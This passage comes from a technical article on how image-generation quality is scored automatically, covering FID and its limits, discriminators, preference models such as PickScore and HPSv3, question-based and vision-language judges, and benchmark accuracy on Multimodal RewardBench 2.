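When the team replaced Inception with DINOv2, a later relative of DINO, the Fréchet distance followed human error rates much more closely. CLIP's features also worked well, and so did DreamSim's, except on ImageNet. The choice of features mattered far more than the formula, since the Fréchet distance and an alternative, the kernel distance, ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same network.

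The participants judged only whether an image could pass for a real one from a fixed dataset, so a Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features may follow realism well and still fail to reflect prompt faithfulness or aesthetic appeal. It also mixes realism with variety. Increasing one generator's guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested category or prompt, made its images more convincing to people but less varied, and its DINOv2 distance got worse.

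Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024), in *EvalGIM*, found that FID can hide whether a generator's strength is quality or diversity. Their evaluation software reports the two separately, using precision for quality (roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space) and coverage for diversity (roughly the share of real images that have a generated one nearby). This helps with diagnosis, but precision is not a reliable measure of realism. Stein and colleagues found that high precision did not consistently go with a high human error rate, even with features whose Fréchet distance agreed well with human judgement.

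### Scores better than real photographs

A more basic problem with FID is that it can score generated images as better than real ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that real ImageNet photographs held out from the training set have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, although people can still easily tell their images from real ones. These generators probably match the average Inception features of the training set very closely but make errors that those features barely capture.

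The paper's alternative divides a generator's Fréchet distance by the distance for held-out real photographs. Real photographs therefore score exactly 1, and a generator that scores 2 is twice as far away. The measure uses six networks, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP, because a generator is less likely to match the statistics of all six by accident. The paper presents the result as more robust than FID alone, but states that it does not replace human evaluation.

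Small changes to a single generator can also move FID in the wrong direction. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) found that stronger guidance and more denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 each improved the quality of individual images but made FID worse. For guidance, the evidence of better quality includes higher scores from ImageReward, which is itself a critic, so it is weaker than a test with people. The result still matters because developers often accept a faster way of generating images once it matches the old FID, and a shortcut that made every image slightly worse could pass that check.

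Developers now train generators to reduce Fréchet distances directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* does this with fixed networks, and *AdvFD* (2026) adds a component that changes as the generator trains. A low distance is weak evidence of quality if it is computed from the same features used to train the generator.

### What a discriminator estimates

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. In a GAN, the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A discriminator scores single images, unlike FID, and needs no reference image, unlike LPIPS, so it seems like a natural critic for choosing among samples.

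What it estimates follows from how it learns. Suppose that it sees equal numbers of real and generated images. Let p(x) be the density of real images at x (how common images like x are among real ones), q(x) the density of generated images, and D(x) the discriminator's output. Standard training rewards the discriminator for assigning high probability to the correct labels, which for each x means maximising

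p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), or D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p(x) / q(x)

An ideal discriminator estimates how much more common an image is among real images than among generated ones. If the image is three times as common among real images, the discriminator's output, D(x), is 0.75.

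This ratio measures how common an image is among real photographs relative to generated ones, not how much people like it. Suppose that half of all real photographs are portraits and half are landscapes, but a generator makes 80% portraits. If the images are otherwise perfect, every portrait scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, and every landscape scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. The landscapes score higher only because the generator makes too few of them. If it made equal numbers of each, every image would score 0.5, even if people preferred some to others.

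The ratio is suited to correcting the mix of generated images, and discriminator rejection sampling, a technique from 2018, uses it that way. It keeps each generated image with probability p(x) / (M q(x)), where M is the largest value of p(x)/q(x) for any image. The density of the images it keeps is proportional to q(x) × p(x)/q(x), which is p(x), the density of real images. In the example, the ratio is 0.625 for portraits and 2.5 for landscapes, so M is 2.5. The procedure therefore keeps a quarter of the portraits and all of the landscapes, which leaves 20 of each from 100 generated images.

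The exact match requires an ideal discriminator, and the procedure can't supply any kind of image that the generator never makes. If some image had a ratio of 1,000, the procedure would discard all but about one image in 1,000, so practical versions relax the rule and accept a less exact match. In the example, always keeping the highest-scoring image would instead return only landscapes.

### Replacing real images with preferred ones

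The ratio can measure preference when people choose which of a generator's own outputs to keep. The density of the kept images is then proportional to q(x), the generator's density, times the chance that people keep x. A discriminator trained to separate kept images from ordinary outputs estimates the ratio of these two densities, so q(x) cancels and leaves the chance of keeping x, up to a constant.

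Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a critic on a looser version of this idea in *Fake it till You Make it*. Their GAN-RM is a classifier that separates 500 images chosen to represent what people like from ordinary outputs of the generator, so it needs no preference pairs. The 500 images came from JourneyDB, a collection of images made with Midjourney, another generator. Because the two sets have different sources, the classifier can learn any difference between them, including Midjourney's typical lighting or colours, whether or not people care about it. A generator that had become better than the 500 examples could even score lower because of its improvements.

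GAN-RM passes an image through CLIP's image network and then a small added network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. After the first round of training, it scores more of the generator's outputs. The highest-scoring ones become extra positive examples, and the image at rank r gets the label e^(−αr), where α sets how quickly labels shrink down the ranking. Low-scoring ones become extra negative examples, and the team retrains the classifier on the larger set. The score depends only on the image, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a cat or a dog.

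Liu and colleagues tested whether GAN-RM could select better images by generating ten per prompt and ranking them by its score. Higher-ranked images also did better on FID and on three preference models, including ImageReward and PickScore. The team also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL, on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring images for each prompt. They compared the results with Diffusion-DPO, which fine-tunes a generator on about a million human choices from Pick-a-Pic.

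| Version | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.790 | 21.235 |
| Best of ten by GAN-RM | 0.072 | 19.650 | 0.890 | 21.311 |
| Fine-tuned with GAN-RM | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.893 | 21.305 |
| Fine-tuned on human choices | 0.180 | 19.869 | 1.033 | 21.628 |

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 500 images used as positive examples improved these scores more than a million human choices did, but with SDXL the human choices did clearly better. The improvements in FID are less informative because the team measured FID against JourneyDB, the source of those 500 images.

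In the only image test that used people, fourteen volunteers compared images for 50 prompts from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the version fine-tuned with GAN-RM. They preferred the fine-tuned version 74.4% of the time, a large margin, though over an old and fairly weak generator. No people judged the best-of-ten images, so the only evidence that GAN-RM selects images people prefer comes from other critics.

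## How do preference models and vision-language judges score an image?

GAN-RM learned what people like from 500 example images and did not use the prompt. Most other critics that score single images learn from captions, ratings or preference pairs, and most also use the prompt. They differ mainly in how they turn an image into a number.

### Scores from CLIP features

CLIP has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encodes images and the other encodes text. Training increases the cosine of the angle between each image's vector and the vector of its own caption, and decreases it for other images' captions. CLIPScore uses this cosine to measure prompt faithfulness:

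cos(image, prompt) = (E_img · E_txt) / (‖E_img‖ ‖E_txt‖)

If the vectors had only two numbers each, a prompt at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 with an image at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with an image at (1, 0). Real scores vary much less. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's scores for 2,400 generated images were mostly between 0.25 and 0.5, which makes it hard to tell good images from mediocre ones. The original definition of CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which is how LAFITE could score 0.82.

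CLIP only has to learn to tell an image's caption from the other captions in the same training batch. It rarely needs to distinguish "a red cube on a blue sphere" from the same caption with the colours swapped, so the two can end up with similar vectors. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that CLIP's text encoder is also limited to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anything later in a long prompt has no effect on the score.

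The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that turns the image vector from CLIP's image encoder into a predicted human rating. It does not use CLIP's text encoder and, like GAN-RM, ignores the prompt. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the predictor's training data included AVA, a set of ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, a set of ratings of generated images.

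Developers have mostly used the aesthetic predictor to filter images, including the training data for Stable Diffusion. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) also used it in *HPSv3* to choose the photographs for a later critic's preference dataset, keeping the top-scoring 10% in each category. Any errors in the predictor therefore affected which photographs the later critic learned from.

### Training on preference pairs

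A preference model learns from choices instead of ratings. Training works as follows:

1. People provide preference pairs, either by choosing directly or by ranking several images. A ranking of nine images gives 36 pairs.
2. A backbone, which is a large network that already knows a lot about images and text, encodes the prompt and each image.
3. A small added network, called a head, turns the result into one number, the score s. Some models use a dot product instead.
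4. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is large when the image people rejected scores higher than the one they preferred.

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If w is the preferred image and l is the rejected one, then

loss = −log P(w beats l) = −log σ(s(w) − s(l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the preferred image scores 0.4 and the rejected one 1.0. The model gives the preferred image a 35% chance of winning, so the loss is −log 0.35, or about 1.04. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the predicted chance, or 0.65, with opposite signs for the two images. A step of half that size raises the preferred image's score to 0.72 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.68. The predicted chance is now 51% and the loss is 0.67. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the scores, so each step also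 changes the scores of other images.

The slope shrinks as the model's prediction improves. If the preferred image already leads by 3 points, the predicted chance is 95% and the slope is 0.05. But if someone clicked the wrong image in such a pair, the slope is 0.95, about 20 times as large. Mislabelled pairs can therefore have a large effect on training.

The loss also never compares images for different prompts. If a model added 5 points to every image for a harbour prompt, the loss would stay the same, so a preference model can have the same problem as Critic X. The backbone may happen to produce a sensible common scale, but this loss doesn't require it.

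### How the main preference models differ

| Critic | Backbone | Training choices | Raters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 137,000 | Trained, paid annotators | Rate prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank 4 to 9 images |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | 584,000 | Web app users, on their own prompts | Pick one of two images or declare a tie |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | 645,000 | Contractors without art training | Rank four images, weighing prompt match against visual appeal |
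| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | Screened annotators, plus Midjourney users | Mostly, pick one of two images by aesthetics, prompt match and coherence |
| Arena's reward model (2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | About 5 million | Visitors to Arena | Vote for the better image |

The three models from 2023 use small backbones that match images with text. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a relative of CLIP. They combined BLIP's image and text features using cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on relevant words in the prompt. With the same training data, the BLIP version was about two percentage points more accurate than a CLIP version. The model quickly began to memorise its training pairs, so the team kept some of BLIP's layers fixed during training.

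PickScore keeps CLIP's two separate encoders, and its score is their dot product multiplied by a learned factor T:

s = T (E_txt · E_img)

In CLIP, T is about 100, so a difference of 0.01 between two cosines becomes a one-point difference in score, which gives a predicted win rate of 73%. Fine-tuning with GAN-RM raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average PickScore by 0.57, and a gap of that size between two images gives a predicted win rate of about 64%.

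Kirstain and colleagues also adapted the loss to handle ties. The target is 100% for the preferred image after a clear choice and 50% for each image after a tie, so training on ties brings the two scores closer. They gave less weight to prompts that appeared often, since a few prompts make up a large share of the data. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times were 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts but 34.9% of its examples.

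For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues focused on bias in the prompts. In DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts that ImageReward also drew on, about 15% of prompts include the artist Greg Rutkowski's name, and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of an art website. These words have little effect on a generator that wasn't trained on images by Rutkowski or from ArtStation, so the team thought it unfair to test generators with them. Some prompts were also contradictory, such as those combining a Renaissance oil painting with hyperrealism. The team had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words. The training labels for each group of four images reflect only one annotator's opinion.

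HPSv3 instead had 9 to 19 people judge most pairs. To qualify, raters had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the raters' choice, except for the Midjourney data, where they used the choices of individual users. They also included real photographs and images from newer generators, because the earlier datasets contained few very high-quality images.

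HPSv3 also outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. It predicts an image's chance of winning by averaging over the possible scores of both images. If the means differ by 2 points and there is no spread, the image with the higher mean has an 88% chance of winning. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. The model can therefore give a less confident prediction for a hard pair without moving the means closer together.

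It is unclear how much this helps, since the 95% filter removes many of the pairs on which people disagree. The filter may also make the model overconfident, because few of the remaining pairs have, say, a 70% preference.

Arena's reward model relies on many individual votes rather than many raters per pair. The votes left after filtering out careless voters and poor prompts cover more than 100 generators and nearly 14 months, according to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. The model's backbone reads the prompt and one image, followed by a special marker. A single linear layer turns the backbone's internal features at that marker into the score.

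The Arena team varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of every training image by up to 5% and its hue by up to 2.5%, and added faint random noise to the pixels. The votes stay the same, so the model is less likely to rely on an exact colour or pixel pattern that winning images happen to share. But the changes are small, so they would not stop it from learning a general preference for, say, saturated images.

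Newer backbones combine image and text much more thoroughly than CLIP, but they need more computation. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) estimate that scoring an image with a preference model built on a vision-language model takes about 160 times as much computation as with one built on CLIP. Fine-tuning on preferences can also make a backbone less versatile. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), models such as ImageReward lose their backbones' general ability to label images.

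### Asking questions about the image

Other critics measure prompt faithfulness by asking a vision-language model, instead of human raters, questions about the prompt. The model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A critic can base its score on either the answer or its probability.

VQAScore asks one question about the whole prompt:

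VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}?")

TIFA uses a language model to split the prompt into N questions with known answers. It then counts how many of the vision-language model's answers are correct. If a_i is the expected answer to question i and â_i is the model's answer, then

TIFA = (1/N) Σ_i 1[â_i = a_i]

where 1[...] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. TIFA shows which parts of the prompt failed, but its language model can leave out a detail when it writes the questions. It also treats a barely correct answer the same as a certain one.

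Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, combines the two methods. The prompts in their GenEval 2 benchmark come from templates, so a matching template can supply one question for every object, attribute, count and relation. Soft-TIFA then averages the probabilities of the correct answers, using either the arithmetic mean (AM) or the geometric mean (GM):

Soft-TIFA_AM = (1/N) Σ_i P(a_i)

Soft-TIFA_GM = (Π_i P(a_i))^(1/N)

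For example, "three pink pigs" has three parts. Suppose one image clearly shows pink pigs but probably shows four of them, while a second image is somewhat unclear on all three parts.

| | Pigs | Pink | Three | TIFA | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.683 | 0.555 |
| Second image | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.683 |

With the arithmetic mean, a high probability for one part can make up for a low one for another, so the two images tie. A low probability lowers the geometric mean more, so the first image scores lower because it has the wrong number of pigs. A single probability of zero would reduce the whole score to zero. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate what share of the parts a generator gets right, and the geometric mean to estimate how often it gets the entire prompt right.

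The geometric mean is not the probability that the whole prompt is right, though. If the answers were independent, that probability would be the product of the parts' scores, which is 0.17 for the first image. The penalty for one error also shrinks as prompts get longer. With nine parts at 0.95 and one at 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.81, even though the image is just as likely to have the wrong number of pigs. This may partly explain why, for all eight generators in the study, the average geometric score was higher than the share of images that people judged fully correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the figures were 44.6% and 31.0%.

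Question-based critics can also be poor at telling good images apart, as DSG was on side-by-side pairs. Kasaei and colleagues found that scores from five such critics, including VQAScore and TIFA, often clustered near 1.

Independent questions can also make no sense, such as whether the pig is pink when the image contains no pig. DSG deals with this by first turning the prompt into a graph of objects and relations. The Arena team uses a similar tree of questions alongside its preference model. If the answer about an object is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. A language model wrote about 18 questions per prompt for 10,000 prompts, and the score is the share of questions answered yes.

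The Arena team has a second checklist for things that should not be in the image, such as scenery when the prompt asked for no background. Every question on it is phrased so that yes means the image complies, which should avoid the trouble with "a church without a steeple". The second checklist applies only when a language model has classified the prompt as strict, because extra details are often welcome. For example, any reasonable background is fine for "cat in red moccasins". Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts to check the model's classifications, which matched their labels 89.5% of the time.

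### Prompting a judge directly

The simplest way to use a vision-language judge is to show it the prompt and two images and ask which image is better. The instructions can also list criteria. To compare generators, the Arena team used a standard judging prompt whose criteria include faithfulness, text rendering and overall quality. The judge gives its reasons, then a comparative score from 1 to 6, an overall winner and a winner on each criterion.

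A judge can also rate each image separately, which is more convenient for large sets. Rating 100 images takes 100 ratings, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. But separate ratings are often too coarse. In tests by Kao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the image people preferred 59.4% of the time when given both images, but rated that image higher only 26.5% of the time when scoring them separately.

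Most of the difference comes from ties, which make that score look much worse than guessing. With a tie counted as half a correct answer, separate ratings scored 58.0%, which implies that the judge gave both images the same rating on about 63% of pairs. Ties explain only part of the gap for a stronger judge, Gemini-3-Flash. It scored 70.8% when it saw both images together and 62.1% with separate ratings after the adjustment for ties. Seeing the images together probably helps it notice small differences.

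A judge that compares two images side by side may favour the first or second because of its position. For example, it might give image A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. Converting each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and averaging the two results corrects for this bias if being first always adds the same amount to an image's log-odds, because that amount cancels out. Here the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, and their average of 0.49 corresponds to a 62% chance that A is better.

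Many judges give a verdict without a probability. For these, the usual correction for position bias is to show the images in both orders and accept the verdict only if it stays the same, as GenArena does. This doubles the number of judgements, and it can't recover a preference that is weaker than the bias. If a judge always picks the first image when two images are close in quality, every close pair becomes a tie.

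### Training a judge to compare images

Developers can also train a vision-language model to judge images without adding a scoring head. UnifiedReward is a generative judge of this kind, which means it gives its judgements as text. Kao and colleagues list it as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It covers both image generation and image understanding, and its training included written reasoning.

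In RewardDance, the score is the probability of one particular word. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, give the model a prompt, two images and instructions that list criteria such as object consistency and text accuracy. They then ask whether image 2 is better than image 1:

r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions)

A larger model wrote the answers and reasons in the training data. In one example, the answer is yes because the dog in the first image has black ears, although the prompt asked for white ones. The team trained the model to give its answer either before or after its reasons. When they use it to train a generator, it answers first, so that the score is available after a single token. At that point the model hasn't written any reasons about the images it is scoring, so written reasons can improve the score only through what it learned from them in training.

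The score also depends on the comparison image. For each prompt, the original generator produces several images, RewardDance compares them in pairs, and one of the top-ranked images becomes the reference. If the reference is far better or far worse than every new image, the scores will all be close to 0 or 1 respectively, making it hard to tell which new image is best. A simpler version of RewardDance scores one image without a reference. Its training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a small additional loss that trains it to answer yes for preferred images and no for rejected ones.

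The team argues that this approach makes better use of a vision-language model than a separate head does, because the model originally learned to predict words. They built versions with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and report that the larger ones give better results. This doesn't make a head a bad choice for large models, and Arena's 27-billion-parameter model, from a year later, still uses one.

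### Learning the criteria

A hand-written list of criteria may leave out something people care about or give too much weight to something they don't. AutoRubric-T2I learns its list from 256 preference pairs:

1. A vision-language model explains why people might have preferred one image in each pair, and turns its explanations into general rules that a judge can check.
2. A second model checks every image against every rule. The result for each rule is the probability that it answers yes.
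3. A regression finds the weights for the rules that best predict people's choices, and the procedure keeps up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights.
4. The first model examines some of the pairs that the current rules get wrong and proposes new rules. The procedure then returns to step 2, for ten rounds in total.

An image's score is Σ_j w_j p_j, where p_j is the probability of a yes for rule j and w_j is the rule's weight. Suppose a rule about the number of objects has a weight of 2 and a rule about natural lighting has a weight of 0.5. Image A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and image B has 0.3 and 0.8. A's lead is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, which the logistic function converts to a 73% predicted chance that people prefer A.

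The regression uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a preference model, but it adjusts only the weights of the rules, not a large network. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the weights of redundant or unhelpful rules to exactly zero. A developer can read the remaining rules and see how much each contributed to a score.

With these rules, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with separate ratings rose from 58.0% to between 62% and 63% on the same test. Learning the rules took only two to four hours on four graphics processors, but scoring an image requires 20 calls to the judge, or about 21 times the computation of a preference model with a similar backbone. The method also relies on more human data than the 256 pairs, because the team used an existing preference model to help select informative pairs from a much larger dataset.

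### Using a generator as a critic

An image generator must already represent a lot about how a picture should look and how it relates to a prompt. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these representations to build a critic from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This generator works on latents (compressed versions of images) and turns them into pixels only at the end.

DiT-Reward first converts an image to a latent z and mixes in a little random noise ε:

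z′ = 0.995 z + 0.005 ε

The noise makes the input more like the noisy latents the generator was originally trained on. More noise would change the image so much that the critic would be scoring a different picture. The generator's network processes the noisy latent together with the prompt. DiT-Reward takes the features from four of the network's 38 layers, averages each set over all positions in the image, and joins the four averages into one vector, which a small head turns into a score.

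Yang and colleagues trained the critic with the Bradley–Terry loss on HPSv3's training mixture, which includes samples from the datasets behind ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. The main version adjusts both the head and the generator's network during training, but a version that trained only the head still gave useful predictions, so the generator's features already contained information about what people prefer. Features from the middle and later layers were the most useful, and combining several layers worked better than using one.

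Averaging over positions may lose some information about where objects are, although the features at each position can already reflect the rest of the image. A critic built from a generator might also have the same weaknesses. If the generator's features barely distinguish five fingers from six, the critic will have trouble penalising the extra finger.

DiT-Reward can score a generator's output without converting it to pixels and back if both models use the same kind of latent. This made scoring 1.65 times as fast as with HPSv3. DiT-Reward has to start from the pixels for images from any other generator.

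## How often do critics agree with people, and does the agreement last?

On a hard set of recent images, the best critics pick the image people prefer about three times out of four, while some popular ones do little better than chance. These figures come from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), a test set for critics released in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. It also covers image editing and other tasks, but the results below are only for its 1,000 text-to-image preference pairs.

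### How the benchmark works

The prompts come from five existing test sets, which cover things like composition, rendered text and world knowledge. Eight generators made the images, among them FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The team then built and used the test as follows:

1. Nine vision-language judges compare the two images in each pair, once in each order, which gives 18 verdicts. The team discards the pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18 of them) are the same.
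2. Three professional annotators, on 85 dollars an hour, rate the remaining pairs without knowing which generator made which image. They assess each image's prompt faithfulness, quality and any text in it, then give an overall preference on a seven-point scale.
3. The team drops pairs if the highest and lowest ratings are more than four points apart, if the average is too close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority vote is a tie. About half of the annotated pairs remain.
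4. Each critic judges the remaining pairs, and the majority vote of the three annotators is the correct answer. A judge that compares images sees each pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. One that always picked the first image would score 50%.

| Critic | Type | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity of CLIP features | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% |
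| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | One yes/no question about the prompt | 58.3% |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | Judge fine-tuned on preferences | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | 74.4% |

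With 1,000 pairs, a critic that guessed would usually score between 47% and 53%, so CLIPScore is indistinguishable from guessing and ImageReward is only just above it. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Training on preferences makes critics more accurate. UnifiedReward is 9.4 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, and PickScore is 7.6 points more accurate than CLIPScore. But the strongest general judges, given only a written prompt, are more accurate than all of the preference models.

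Hu and colleagues suggest that the older preference models do badly because they were trained on images from much weaker generators. PickScore fits this explanation. It scored 70.5% on its own test in 2023, about 12 points more than on Multimodal RewardBench 2. That benchmark isn't obviously harder in general, since Kao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was 70.8% accurate on its pairs and 70.3% accurate on pairs from PickScore's data. However, PickScore's 2023 score also benefited from training and test data that came from the same app, and from partial credit for ties.

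Asking a judge several times doesn't help much. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge, on a sample of pairs from the benchmark's four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 71.3% to 72.5%, and the Qwen3-VL judges didn't improve at all. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so these judges must repeat most of their errors.

### What the filters do to the figures

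Dropping easy pairs lowers critics' scores. If a critic is right on 98% of easy pairs and 60% of the others, and there are equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 79% on all the pairs but 60% without the easy ones. A critic's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which drops easy pairs, is therefore not an estimate of how often it would be right on randomly chosen images.

The filter also removes some pairs that are not easy. It ran before the annotators saw the images, so a pair counted as easy if the judges agreed, even if they were wrong. If all nine judges preferred an image with a flaw that people would have hated, the filter removed the pair. The benchmark therefore can't reveal mistakes that all nine judges share.

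A further, smaller problem affects judges that took part in the filtering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the other eight judges all pick the correct image in both orders, they give 16 matching verdicts. The team then discards the pair if GPT-5 is right at least once, because the total reaches 17, and keeps it only if GPT-5 is wrong both times. The remaining pairs therefore include too many of GPT-5's mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro was not among the nine judges, so part of its lead may come from avoiding this bias.

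Dropping pairs that divided the annotators raises human agreement to 95.3%. In ImageReward's much less selective test, annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. If 95.3% were the true rate of agreement between independent raters, the limit that rater disagreement puts on a critic's score would be close to 100%, and nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's errors would be its own.

Three new annotators would probably agree less often on these pairs than the original three did, for two reasons. First, the team selected pairs using the same ratings from which it then calculated agreement, so pairs on which the annotators agreed by luck could pass the filter and count as perfect agreement. Three people flipping coins would all match a quarter of the time. Second, the annotation company's reviewers checked disagreements and corrected ratings where necessary, so the final ratings were not fully independent. Even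 so, the gap of about 20 points between the annotators and the best judge is too large for luck to explain most of it.

The 74.4% is thus an accuracy on pairs that most people find clear but judges find difficult. It is useful for comparing critics, but a poor guide to how often a critic will be right in practice.

### Two images from the same generator

About 57% of the pairs contain two images by the same generator, and critics do much worse on these.

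| Judge | Different generators | Same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.0% | 59.1% |

When two images come from different generators, one generator is often better than the other. In the benchmark, GPT-Image-1 won 60.4% of its comparisons and FLUX won 36.8%. A critic that had learned only to recognise each generator's style could beat chance on such pairs by always choosing the image from the stronger generator, but it would be right half the time on two images from the same generator.

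The lower figures matter more for choosing among samples and for training, because both involve comparing images from the same generator. Qwen3-VL-32B looks like a reasonable critic at 71.0% agreement but a rather weak one at 59.1%.

Ranking whole generators is easier still, because errors on individual pairs of images average out. For *WeGenBench* (2026), human experts compared images side by side, judging aesthetics and prompt faithfulness separately. The best automatic method for prompt faithfulness ranked the generators almost as the experts did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. On individual pairs, its AUROC was only 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

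### Newer judges and easier questions

Several tests from 2026 report much higher agreement than 74%, mostly because their tasks are easier. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), judges answered 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 images, each made by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from a real user's prompt. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator 93.0% of the time, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%.

A judge that answers each question with 93% accuracy would get 1.3 of the 18 questions about each image wrong on average. If the errors were independent, it would get every answer right for only 27% of images (0.93 to the power of 18). Errors probably cluster on difficult images, so the true share would be higher.

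In *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images show correct knowledge of the world, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human labels on 94.5% of single questions and 88.1% of whole cases. If nearly all the correct answers were yes, a judge that always answered yes would also score well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for the questions and 0.76 for the cases, so the agreement was well above chance.

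*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 450 randomly sampled pairs of images, with the two images in each pair coming from different generators. Humans and critics could prefer either image or call a tie. A Qwen3.5-based judge with a checklist matched the human label for prompt faithfulness on 84.7% of pairs. Specialised critics matched it on 81.3% for visual quality and 76.0% for aesthetics. Most disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one image. Counting these as acceptable raises overall agreement from 80.7% to 92.2%.

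These results do not show that this Qwen judge is better than Gemini 3 Pro, because Wang and colleagues did not remove easy pairs and asked about one quality at a time rather than an overall preference. Each case in their test also included the critic's decision. If the annotators could see it, they may have been more likely to agree with it.

Some researchers now check judges against other judges instead of people. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) compared its judge with larger models on whether images satisfied statements in a checklist. The judge agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 90.2% of statements and with Claude Opus 5.5 on a smaller share, 86.2%, because Claude graded more strictly. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 93.4%. This is a cheap way to check that a small judge can replace a large one, but it can't detect errors that all the models make or establish how strict a judge should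 be.

### The best critic depends on the task

A critic can be much better at judging some qualities of an image than others, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, built separate sets of preference pairs for prompt match, safety, visual artefacts and bias. For the artefact pairs, they blurred a normal image, or masked a part such as a hand and had another model fill in a distorted version. For some of the safety pairs, they covered the explicit part of an image with a harmless object. The table leaves out pairs that a critic rated as a tie.

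| Critic | Prompt match | Safety | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 41.3% | 93.5% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 42.2% | 89.6% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 38.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9% | 78.9% | 70.4% |

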